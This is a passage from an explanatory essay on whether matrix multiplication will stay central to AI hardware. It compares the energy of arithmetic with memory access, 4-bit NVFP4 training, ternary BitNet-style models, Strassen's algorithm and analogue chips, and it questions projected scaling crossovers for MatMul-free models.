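If someone did find a primitive that scaled well, the first delay would be developing a chip for it. Hooker cites 2019 figures that put a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and two to three years of development. She also cites an estimate by Google's Jeff Dean that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Yazdanbakhsh notes that AI models now change every few months. So a designer who starts today has to guess what models will need in about 2029, and matrix multiplication is the safest guess.

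Nobody will order the chip until it has software, and few people will write software for a chip that nobody uses. Companies have failed at this stage before. In the 1980s, Multiflow sold computers that relied on the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, to find operations the machine could do in parallel. The company showed that the approach worked but did not last long. A later design, EPIC, relied on compilers in the same way. According to Yazdanbakhsh, those compilers weren't good enough at the time, and customers were reluctant to leave their existing software. A new AI primitive would also need compilers and libraries, along with engineers who knew how to program it. Hooker expects such skills to get scarcer as chips become more varied.

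Existing methods also keep improving. Hooker recalls that for much of the late twentieth century, specialised machines were rarely worth building because the next generation of ordinary processors soon overtook them. A new primitive could lose its advantage in the same way. If it cost a quarter as much as today's methods but took two years to adopt, and the cost of existing methods halved every year, it would have no advantage by then unless it had also improved.

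A leading AI lab has particular reasons to wait. Its chips, training software and scaling curves are all based on matrix products. To switch, it would have to take researchers and computing time away from its next model, and rivals would pull ahead. Even if the switch succeeded, rivals could copy the method without having taken the risk. A lab would therefore probably want to see a large model working before it committed, but outsiders can't afford to train one.

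An easier route is to start with tasks that need only a small model and that ordinary chips handle badly. Gerlach and colleagues are targeting particle physics, where detectors need answers extremely fast. Physicists in this field already use FPGAs, which can run a gate network without a new chip design. Another approach is to prepare the software in advance. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises language researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would also give chipmakers a reason to build it.

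Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest in Computer Architecture Today that AI could break the deadlock by searching for algorithms and chip designs that suit each other. AI that is good at low-level programming could also write much of the missing software, perhaps including the fast GPU code that Belcak and Wattenhofer lacked. Manufacturing a new chip would still take months, as it has for Tensordyne's Napier.

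## The case that matrix multiplication will stay: where the cost lies and what has already been saved

Even with a chip and software to support it, a new primitive would have to save enough to justify the switch. The case for keeping matrix multiplication is that multiplying numbers accounts for only a small part of the time and energy that AI uses, and that chipmakers have already removed most of that part by using numbers with fewer bits.

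### What arithmetic and memory cost

Luo and Sun estimated L-Mul's savings from energy figures that Mark Horowitz published in 2014. Those figures also cover memory, which their estimate left out. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, lists them next to the area of each circuit, for chips made with an old 45-nanometre process:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
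|---|---|---|
| Add, 8-bit integers | 0.03 | 36 |
| Add, 32-bit integers | 0.1 | 137 |
| Add, 16-bit floating point | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| Add, 32-bit floating point | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Multiply, 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply, 16-bit floating point | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply, 32-bit floating point | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 | |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | |

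Fetching one 32-bit number from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes as much energy as 173 multiplications of such numbers. If a chip had to fetch a new weight from DRAM for every multiplication, eliminating the energy used by the multiplication would save less than 1 percent of the total.

Floating-point addition also needs a fairly large circuit, because the circuit has to line up the exponents of the two numbers before it can add them. At 16 bits, the adder is 83 percent as large as the multiplier. A dot product needs the adder even without multipliers, so removing the multipliers would free only about half the area. BitNet avoids this problem by adding whole numbers.

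Newer chips use much less energy for both arithmetic and memory access, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 picojoules and DRAM access at about 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, compared with about 430 by Horowitz's figures.

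The gap between the energy needed to fetch a weight and the energy needed to compute with it is similar with the latest memory and 4-bit numbers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) estimates that a stack of HBM4, the fast DRAM in current AI chips, draws 40 watts while delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second. That is 24 picojoules per byte, or 12 for a 4-bit weight. Dally describes a 5-nanometre test chip from NVIDIA that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, or 0.021 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. This was a best case, at very low voltage and with half the inputs equal to zero. But even if the arithmetic took ten times as much energy, fetching a weight would still take as much energy as 58 multiply-accumulates.

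Dally also estimates, in Tech Design Forum's *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally*, that a chip storing weights as exponents could replace multiplication with shifts and additions and use just 0.01 picojoules per step. At that point, he says, "It becomes all about moving the data around."

Processing instructions also uses energy. By Dally's 45-nanometre figures, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. A tensor core instruction multiplies two small matrices at once, which takes 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead. On an ordinary CPU core, the overhead is proportionally much larger. An instruction that adds two 16-bit integers uses about 250 picojoules, although the addition itself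 takes only 0.03.

This is an argument for matrix multiplication in particular, because it is so regular that one instruction can start a large amount of work. An operation whose steps take less computation but are less regular, such as a tree that sends each token down a different branch, can add more overhead from instructions and memory than it saves on arithmetic.

### What a partial saving is worth

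Suppose that a share f of the total cost becomes k times cheaper and the rest stays the same. The new cost is (1 - f) + f/k of the old one, so the overall gain is:

```
gain = 1 / ((1 - f) + f/k)
```

Under Amdahl's law, making arithmetic cheaper can save no more than arithmetic's share of the total cost. If arithmetic makes up half of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, efficiency improves by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even free arithmetic would only double efficiency, because the other half of the cost would remain.

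| Share of cost affected (f) | 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

A tenfold overall gain would thus require a primitive that affects more than 90 percent of the cost, however cheap it is.

The value of f depends on the task and on whether we are measuring time or energy. For time, Ivanov and colleagues measured the share of matrix products in BERT at 61 percent, which gave the limit of about 2.6. For energy, we can make a rough estimate from the H100's specifications. The chip draws up to 700 watts and does up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives the same ratio, 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt. If the arithmetic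 itself takes 0.15 picojoules, f is about a fifth, and cutting the energy used for arithmetic to a tenth would improve the chip's efficiency by a factor of 1.2.

The 0.15 figure is a general estimate for modern processors, not a measurement of the H100, so the true share of energy that goes to arithmetic could well be a third or a tenth. The figure also includes additions, which none of the proposals for dense layers eliminate. The chip only reaches 0.7 picojoules when its arithmetic units are fully used, and when they wait for data from memory, arithmetic's share is even smaller.

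### Why generating text leaves the arithmetic units idle

Generating text for one user is memory-bound even on a CPU, which has much slower arithmetic than an AI chip. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives typical CPU figures of about 1 trillion operations and 50 gigabytes of memory traffic per second, so the CPU must do 20 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When a model with 4-bit weights generates one token, it uses each half-byte weight in two operations. That is only 4 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle four-fifths of the time. When the same CPU reads a prompt of 500 tokens, it does 2,000 operations per byte, 100 times the number needed to keep the units busy, so faster arithmetic could help there and in training.

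AI chips must reuse data loaded from memory much more than CPUs do to keep their arithmetic units busy. For NVIDIA's Rubin, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations and 22 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 1,600 operations per byte. With 4-bit weights, the chip has to process about 400 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory traffic, limits its speed. The H100 with 16-bit weights needed about 300 tokens.

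Mixture-of-experts models need even more tokens at once. The language model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sends each token through 22 of the 512 experts in a layer, so with 400 tokens, each expert processes only 17 on average. To raise that average to 400, a system would have to generate text for more than 9,000 users at the same time.

Ma and Patterson of Google expect the imbalance to get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Mixture-of-experts models, long texts and models that write out long chains of reasoning all add to the demand for memory. Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research. Three are new kinds of memory or new ways to connect it to the processor, and the fourth is faster links between chips. None aims to make arithmetic more efficient, and they describe extra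 computing power as relatively easy to deliver.

### Smaller weights and smaller circuits

Supporters of ternary weights have a good reply, which is that such weights also reduce memory traffic. How much this helps depends on what else the chip has to read. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and for each token of a text it stores 2,048 numbers per layer in its KV cache. At two bytes per number, a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.07 gigabytes. To generate the next token, the chip reads the weights once for all users and the cache of every user:

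| Data read for each step of generation | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Ternary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user | 17.1 GB | 5.6 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 48 users | 67.5 GB | 56.0 GB | 53.3 GB |

In the table, a 4-bit weight takes up 4.5 bits and a ternary one 1.75, including scaling factors. For a single user, ternary weights could make generation six times as fast as with 16-bit weights and twice as fast as with 4-bit ones. With 48 users, about as many as fit on an H100, generation would be only 27 percent faster than with 16-bit weights and 5 percent faster than with 4-bit ones, because most of the traffic then comes from the cache, which ternary weights don't shrink. Storing the cache in fewer bits would increase the weights' share of the traffic again, but it works just as well with ordinary multipliers. Ternary weights are therefore most useful on phones and laptops, where PrismML sells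 them.

They also reduce how much memory a company has to buy, and memory has become expensive. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35 percent per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, partly because taller stacks are harder to manufacture. In 2026, unexpected demand drove up the prices of all kinds of memory. In December 2026, Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. DRAM chips are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

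A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 563 at 4.5 bits, and 219 with ternary weights stored at 1.75 bits each. Rubin chips have 288 gigabytes each, so the 16-bit version needs seven of them and the 4.5-bit version almost fills two. The ternary version fits on one, with 69 gigabytes left for users' caches. During a shortage, this could be worth more to a company than any saving in arithmetic. But ordinary chips can store ternary weights too, so the shortage is a much stronger reason to adopt such weights than to build chips without multipliers.

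The case for such chips has to rest on the space they save. In Dally's list, an 8-bit multiplier is eight times as large as an 8-bit adder. A designer could fill the freed area with memory, as Tensordyne has done with its logarithmic chip, and on-chip memory uses far less energy than DRAM. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules from a memory of a few kilobytes next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from one of a few megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from DRAM.

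However, on-chip memory is small compared with a large model. Tensordyne's chip has 256 megabytes, so holding even the ternary version of a trillion-weight model would take more than 850 chips. Ma and Patterson recall that Cerebras and Groq, two companies founded about a decade ago, tried to avoid DRAM by filling very large chips with memory. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

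Adders might be more useful inside the memory. Putting small processors on the memory chips would give five to ten times the standard bandwidth per watt, according to Ma and Patterson, but those chips have little room for logic and can't get rid of much heat. An adder-only circuit would suit those limits. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip directly underneath the memory, which they expect to cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. Heat is a problem there too, so they suggest running the arithmetic more slowly, since text generation needs so little of it. At low speed, ordinary multipliers might be good enough.

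### How 4-bit numbers shrink the multiplier

NVIDIA has already achieved much of the savings that the alternatives promise. Dally (2024) reports in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* that the inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, and its energy efficiency 1,250-fold. Dally attributes a factor of 32 in the speedup to smaller number formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, and a factor of 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3, and larger chips and skipping zeros contributed a factor of 2 each.

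Using fewer bits reduces the energy of multiplication much more than that of addition. This is why smaller formats help so much, and also why L-Mul saves less at 8 bits than at 16. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, while a 32-bit addition takes only about three times as much as an 8-bit addition.

In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, multiplication is already almost as simple as addition. Each number has a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each nonzero magnitude is 1 or 1.5 times a power of two. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents and handles one of three cases: 1 × 1, 1 × 1.5 or 1.5 × 1.5. This is nearly the same as multiplying by adding logarithms.

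Eight values wouldn't be enough for a whole network, so each block of 16 numbers has its own scaling factor, which takes 8 bits. That brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. A further factor covers the whole matrix. The program usually picks the factor so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. Take the first column of weights from the ternary example, treated as a very short block:

```
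weights          ÷ 0.15        4-bit value     × 0.15

 0.9              6.00             6            0.9
-0.6             -4.00            -4           -0.6
 0.1              0.67             0.5          0.075
 0.3              2.00             2            0.3
```

For the inputs 4, 1, -3 and 5, these weights give 4.275, compared with the exact answer of 4.2 and the ternary answer of 4.0. Unlike ternary rounding, the format stores 0.9 and 0.3 as different values.

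### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) showed that a language model can learn with most of its arithmetic in this format. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using an architecture that combines attention with Mamba layers, a type of recurrent layer. It trained a second model in 8 bits for comparison.

The 4-bit model's error stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did slightly better on average in mathematics and in languages other than English, but almost 3 points worse in programming. NVIDIA suspects the programming gap could be noise in the tests.

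Training didn't work with every dense layer in 4 bits. The model's error went out of control, mainly because of the last few layers, so NVIDIA kept 16 percent of the dense layers in 16 bits. Attention's own matrix products also stayed in higher precision, as did the master copy of the weights. Two further measures dealt with rounding errors:

- Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two nearest values. The number 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60 percent and 3 with a probability of 40 percent, so that the errors in the training corrections average out. Ordinary rounding would always turn it into 2.
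- A Hadamard transform spreads unusually large numbers over their neighbours. For example, it can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which is easier to store with a shared scaling factor. Applying it to both matrices leaves their product unchanged.

NVIDIA's paper doesn't report how much faster training became, but the formula for partial savings gives an upper limit. NVIDIA lists 4-bit products as 4 times as fast as 16-bit ones on one version of the Blackwell chip and 6 times as fast on another. With 84 percent of the dense arithmetic in 4 bits, the dense layers would run at most 2.7 times as fast as in 16 bits on the first version and 3.3 times as fast on the second. Running them entirely in 8 bits would already double their speed, so using 4 bits would speed them up by a further factor of at most 1.4 or 1.7.

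Large models are now trained this way. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, again with some layers in higher precision. By the usual rule, that is about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the total for Llama 3 405B. To measure how much the 4-bit format reduced quality, NVIDIA copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit version's error was higher by less than 0.4 percent. Training became unstable at one point, but the number format was not the cause, because the 16-bit copy had the same problem.

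Outside NVIDIA, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 with its experts' weights in a 4-bit format, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters. In the reading notes *DeepSeek V4 Infra*, jianyuh (2026) writes that DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, which means training with the rounding in place, as BitNet does.

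Using 4-bit precision still reduces model quality somewhat. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026), the best complete 4-bit method raised the error of a 430-million-parameter model by about 1 percent compared with 16 bits. Whether such gaps grow or shrink in larger training runs also matters for ternary weights, which are coarser than 4-bit ones.

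### What is left for ternary arithmetic to save

The remaining saving in arithmetic looks small. If halving the bits again cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, Horowitz's figure of 0.2 picojoules for 8 bits becomes 0.05 for 4 bits. Adding the result to a 32-bit integer total takes another 0.1 picojoules. A ternary chip would avoid the multiplication but not the addition, saving a third of the energy used for arithmetic. If arithmetic accounts for a fifth of the chip's energy, that is about 7 percent overall. This estimate extrapolates from old figures, and real designs add up the results in various formats, but the true saving would have to be several times larger to justify a new kind of chip by itself.

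Ternary weights still take less memory, at 1.75 bits each compared with 4.5 in NVIDIA's method. BitNet loses part of this advantage because its activations have 8 bits. NVIDIA's method rounds activations as well as weights to 4 bits, which halves the traffic for activations.

NVIDIA's 4-bit training method computes all three matrix products in a training step with 4-bit inputs in most dense layers, while ternary training still needs ordinary multiplication for one of the three. A developer can therefore save more on training today with an NVIDIA chip than with BitNet's method on a hypothetical ternary chip, unless the ternary method also adopts 4-bit numbers for that product.

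NVIDIA's chips are also becoming less suitable for BitNet. Rubin does 35 quadrillion operations per second in NVFP4 but, according to Tom's Hardware, only 0.25 quadrillion with 8-bit integers, which BitNet uses for its activations. Software could convert those integers to 16-bit floating point without loss, but that format reaches only 4 quadrillion, about a ninth of the 4-bit rate. Supporters of the hardware lottery idea could fairly cite this as another example, since nothing in the mathematics of ternary weights makes them nine times slower.

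Ordinary chips could also overtake an alternative before it reached the market. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 2.7 over three years of development. A design 1.8 times as efficient as today's best chip (the result for f = 0.5 and k = 10) would be behind by the time it went on sale, unless it could use the same improvements in manufacturing and memory.

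### Using fewer multiplications in each layer

Developers can also reduce the number of multiplications on their existing hardware, for example by giving the weight matrix a structure that needs fewer weights. A dense matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. A structured layer can split the inputs into 64 groups of 64 and multiply each group by its own small matrix. It then shuffles the results so that each new group contains one number from every old group, and multiplies each new group by another small matrix. Every input can still influence every output, but the two steps together have only 524,288 weights, 32 times fewer. Each small product is an ordinary matrix multiplication that a tensor core can run.

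Such a layer can represent far fewer functions than a dense one of the same width, so a fair comparison gives both networks the same amount of computation and lets the structured one be wider. *Compute Better Spent* (2024), by Shikai Qiu and colleagues, proposes replacing dense layers with structured matrices at equal computation. If a structured layer did better at every size, the field could switch to it without a new chip, and matrix multiplication would remain the basic operation.

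In *Change the Product, Keep the Parameters*, Koziev and Oseledets (2026) keep all the weights but use only some of them for each token. In the simplest version, they split a layer's inputs and outputs into two halves, so the weight matrix consists of four blocks. An ordinary layer multiplies each block by the matching half of the input. Theirs skips one of the two blocks that connect different halves, depending on the token's position in the text, so each token needs three block products instead of four. Applying the rule again inside the blocks reduces the arithmetic to 9/16 of the original.

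They chose this rule because it preserves two useful properties of matrix multiplication. Two such layers in a row are equivalent to a single layer of the same kind, and some setting of the weights leaves the input unchanged. They also proved that no method can compute the two-halves rule exactly with less computation.

To test it, they trained two language models with about 110 million parameters on 12.3 billion tokens, one with ordinary layers and one with the new rule in the wide dense layers that follow attention. The new model generated text 6.2 to 7.8 percent faster. The gain is small because those layers hold only about 39 percent of the weights the model uses to generate a token. By the formula for partial savings, cutting their running time to 9/16 would speed up generation by a factor of 1.2 at best. Attention and other fixed work, such as choosing each token from the model's predictions,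 probably account for much of the gap between that limit and the measured speedup.

The new model also did worse on all three tests, scoring 3.8 percent against 6.6 percent on programming problems, for example. With scores that low and only one training run per model, the size of the loss is uncertain. But a 7 percent speedup would not be worth even a small drop in quality, since a developer could get the same result by making an ordinary model slightly smaller.

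Their measurements of single layers are more impressive. With the inputs and outputs split into 256 groups, the rule needs 128 times less arithmetic than an ordinary layer. For a layer with the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 32,768 tokens at a time, it ran 11.5 times as fast on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Most of the theoretical saving was therefore lost on real hardware, even though the smaller pieces are still matrix products. Nobody has trained a model with that many groups, and each token would use less than 1 percent of the weights in such a layer.

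### Faster algorithms for the same product

Mathematicians have found ways to compute exactly the same product with fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices normally takes eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

```
M1 = (A11 + A22) × (B11 + B22)        C11 = M1 + M4 - M5 + M7
M2 = (A21 + A22) × B11                C12 = M3 + M5
M3 = A11 × (B12 - B22)                C21 = M2 + M4
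M4 = A22 × (B21 - B11)                C22 = M1 - M2 + M3 + M6
M5 = (A11 + A12) × B22
M6 = (A21 - A11) × (B11 + B12)
M7 = (A12 - A22) × (B21 + B22)
```

For instance, the top right entry of the answer should be A11 × B12 + A12 × B22. Adding M3 and M5 gives this because their A11 × B22 terms have opposite signs and cancel.

The method replaces one multiplication with 14 extra additions and subtractions, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the entries can also be large blocks of a matrix, which take far more work to multiply than to add. The program can use the same method again to multiply those blocks, and each round reduces the number of multiplications by an eighth. For n × n matrices, the total then grows as roughly n^2.81 instead of n³.

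For 4 × 4 matrices, the usual method tak 64 multiplications and two rounds of Strassen's method take 49. In 2022, AlphaTensor, an AI system from DeepMind, found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic with single bits, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve, a later system in which language models write and improve programs, found a method with 48 that also works for ordinary numbers. This record saves 2 percent of the multiplications in Strassen's method. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14.

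Other researchers study how fast the work has to grow as matrices become extremely large. In the best known methods, the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 2.37. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered this exponent slightly in August, and *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) followed in October. These results have no direct use in AI, because the methods involve so much extra work that they would be faster only for matrices far larger than any computer could store.

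Strassen's method is practical in principle, but a rough calculation shows why it helps so little on AI chips. One round saves a block multiplication but needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks. In an ordinary product, the additions take almost no extra time because tensor cores add up results as they multiply. A simple version of Strassen's method has to read the blocks from memory and write the sums back. On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the saved multiplication outweighs this extra memory traffic only when the matrices are at least about 32,000 wide. Nemotron 3 Ultra, by comparison, is 8,192 wide. Programmers can make the method worthwhile for smaller matrices by merging many of the additions with other steps, but one round still saves at most an eighth of the multiplications.

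Strassen's method also works badly with small number formats. It adds entries of each matrix before multiplying, and the sum of two 4-bit numbers often can't be represented in 4 bits. For example, NVFP4 can represent 6 and 0.5 but not 6.5. To save one multiplication in eight, a chip would have to either round the sums, which makes the result inexact, or multiply in 8 bits at half the speed or less.

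### Analogue and photonic chips

Some engineers would rather keep the matrix product and compute it with a physical process instead of digital logic. In an analogue chip, each weight is the electrical conductance of a component in a grid. The inputs are voltages, and the current through each component is its voltage times its conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the total is a dot product. Photonic chips do something similar with light, by dimming or combining beams and measuring the result with detectors. Both kinds of chip can keep the weights in the hardware, which avoids fetching them from memory. But noise limits their precision, and they have to convert digital numbers into physical signals and back. A large grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication. For example, a grid of 256 by 256 does 65,536 multiplications but converts only 256 inputs and 256 outputs.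 Attention is harder, because the chip would have to keep rewriting its grid, and steps such as softmax usually go back to digital circuits. Such chips would still need networks built from matrix products, so their success would make it harder for a different basic operation to catch on.

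## Whether quality and savings hold at scale

An operation that uses fewer resources is useful only if the network still learns as much from its training. Several groups have come close to achieving this with small models. But training the largest model that Zhu and colleagues built without ordinary matrix products took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate, and training Llama 3 405B took more than 20,000 times as many. Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about what would happen between those two scales.

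### The projected crossover at 10²³ operations

Zhu and colleagues trained their MatMul-free model in three sizes, each alongside a transformer with the same number of parameters and training tokens. They then averaged each model's accuracy on six tests of common sense and school science:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Transformer | MatMul-free | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
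| 370 million | 15 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.1 | 40.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 48.0 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 50.7 | 49.9 | 0.8 |

"Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling" reports that the gap between its models and the transformers narrows as the models grow, but the gap in average scores more than doubles at the middle size and then returns to its starting value at the largest. (The six scores listed for the smallest MatMul-free model average 40.0, which would make the first gap 1.1.) The claim looks better after allowing for guessing, which would score about 33 on these tests. The MatMul-free model misses 14 percent of the transformer's gain over guessing at the smallest size, 13 percent at the middle one and 5 percent at the largest. However, one of the tests has only 500 questions, so luck alone can move its score by two points,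 and differences of a point or less in the average don't mean much.

Their bolder claim concerns loss, the models' error in predicting text. They fitted a scaling curve to each design and found that loss falls more steeply for the MatMul-free model. Extended to larger budgets, the curves cross at about 10²³ operations, beyond which the MatMul-free model would have the lower loss for the same number of operations. The researchers counted a ternary addition as a full operation, so the crossover in cost would come earlier on a chip that did such additions efficiently. They describe 10²³ as roughly the training budget of Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 70B, but by the usual rule those models took 7 to 8 × 10²³ operations, so the predicted crossover is well within the compute that companies already use to train mid-sized models.

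The trouble is how far the curves have to reach. The three budgets span a factor of 49, and the crossover lies another factor of 62 beyond the largest. A small error in the slope therefore moves it enormously. Suppose that the MatMul-free model's loss is 2 percent higher than the transformer's at the smallest budget and 1 percent higher at the largest. If the gap keeps shrinking at that rate, it reaches zero near 10²³, as in the projection. These invented figures show what happens if one measurement is slightly off:

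| Gap at the smallest budget | Gap at the largest budget | Projected crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 8 × 10²² |
| 2.0% | 0.5% | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | never |

Changing one model's loss by half a percent moves the crossover by a factor of more than ten in either direction, and a one percent change can eliminate it. Soon after the paper appeared in 2024, a critic argued similarly in an online discussion that honest error bars on the slope would include the transformer's slope, and that "always worse" would be well within the plausible range.

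The same critic pointed out that uneven tuning could produce a crossover by accident. If the small MatMul-free models had a poor learning rate and the large one a good rate, the small models would do worse than they should, the curve would look steeper, and the projected crossover would move closer. This mistake is easy to make because ternary models need quite different learning rates from ordinary ones, and researchers have much less experience choosing them. The three runs also used different amounts of text per parameter (41, 77 and 37 tokens), which makes it harder to attribute a change in the gap to the size of the budget.

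Nobody appears to have published a larger run of this design. The paper's revised version added the Loihi 2 measurements, but its largest trained model still has 2.7 billion parameters.

### How much the baseline can change the result

Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, tested how much such choices matter, using models small enough to train on a laptop. An earlier project had reported that a ternary model with 60,000 parameters beat an ordinary transformer of the same size by 22 percent. The ternary model combines a recurrent unit, a small filter and a simplified form of attention. Veldanda repeated the comparison in 98 training runs on children's stories, with one fixed recipe and usually three random starting points for each model.

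With a short training budget, the transformer's shape mattered more than anything else. A model with 60,000 parameters can have one wide layer, six narrow ones or something in between, and the worst of five shapes had a 22.6 percent higher loss than the best. In full precision, the mixed design's loss was 19 percent lower than the worst transformer's but only 1 percent lower than the best one's, a difference within the noise. When Veldanda tried three of the shapes again with eight times as much training, the one that had been best became the worst. The mixed design now clearly beat the transformers, but a plain recurrent network did better still. A researcher who tested only one transformer shape could therefore have found either a tie or a large advantage for the mixed design.

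The experiment also measured how much ternary weights increased each design's loss. With longer training, this increase fell from 21 to 5 percent for the transformer that started out best, but rose from 25 to 28 percent for the plain recurrent network and from 17 to 20 percent for the mixed design. The recurrent result would count against Zhu and colleagues' model, which is both ternary and recurrent, but the smallest version of their model is 6,000 times larger than those in the experiment. Veldanda also gives several reasons for caution, including that the transformers kept 11 to 22 percent of their parameters in full precision, against about 2 percent for the others, and that the ternary runs used a learning rate chosen for ordinary training.

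### Ternary transformers with more training

Ternary models that keep attention have had much more training. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²² operations, half the projected crossover. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes it as the only publicly available ternary model of significant scale at the time of that research.

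BitNet's results were good for its size. *Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua propose 1.58-bit AI model* gives its average accuracy as 54.2 percent, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 48.7 for the next-best model, SmolLM2 1.7B. Rounding Qwen's weights to 4 bits lowered its score to 52.2, below BitNet's. This is strong evidence that a ternary model can be useful, but weaker evidence about how much ternary weights reduce quality, because three organisations trained these models on different data, and better data could hide a loss from rounding.

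The Spectra project avoided this by training its own models for comparison. *Surprising Effectiveness of pretraining Ternary Language Model at Scale* covers ternary and ordinary models from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, along with ordinary models that the team rounded to fewer bits after training. It found that ternary models improve faster than ordinary ones as their size in bits grows. A 16-bit weight takes about ten times as much space as a ternary one, so a ternary model has about ten times as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same size in bits. This comparison suits someone choosing a model for a phone, but not someone paying for training, because training ten times as many parameters on the same number of tokens takes ten times as many operations.

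The follow-up, *Spectra 1.1*, fitted a scaling law to ternary models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens:

```
loss = 2.19 + 4.73 / N^0.32 + 5.18 / D^0.81
```

N is the number of parameters in millions, and D is the number of training tokens in billions. D has the larger exponent, and the Spectra team concludes that ternary models gain more from extra data than from extra parameters. *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models*, a workshop version of the same work, adds that ternary models gain more from extra data than ordinary models do.

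The formula supports this advice only up to a point. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, doubling the data would lower the loss by about 0.20, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.10. At 100 billion tokens, doubling the data would lower it by only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for doubling the parameters, because the data term is already small. The team nevertheless trained models with up to 3.6 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the largest kept improving. Training the largest took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, and the workshop paper describes the resulting family as competitive with Meta's Llama 1 7B. Llama 1 dates from 2023, though, and some of Spectra's training text came from carefully filtered collections that didn't exist then.

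The constant 2.19 combines the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, with any error from ternary rounding that doesn't shrink as models grow. A fit to ternary models alone can't separate the two.

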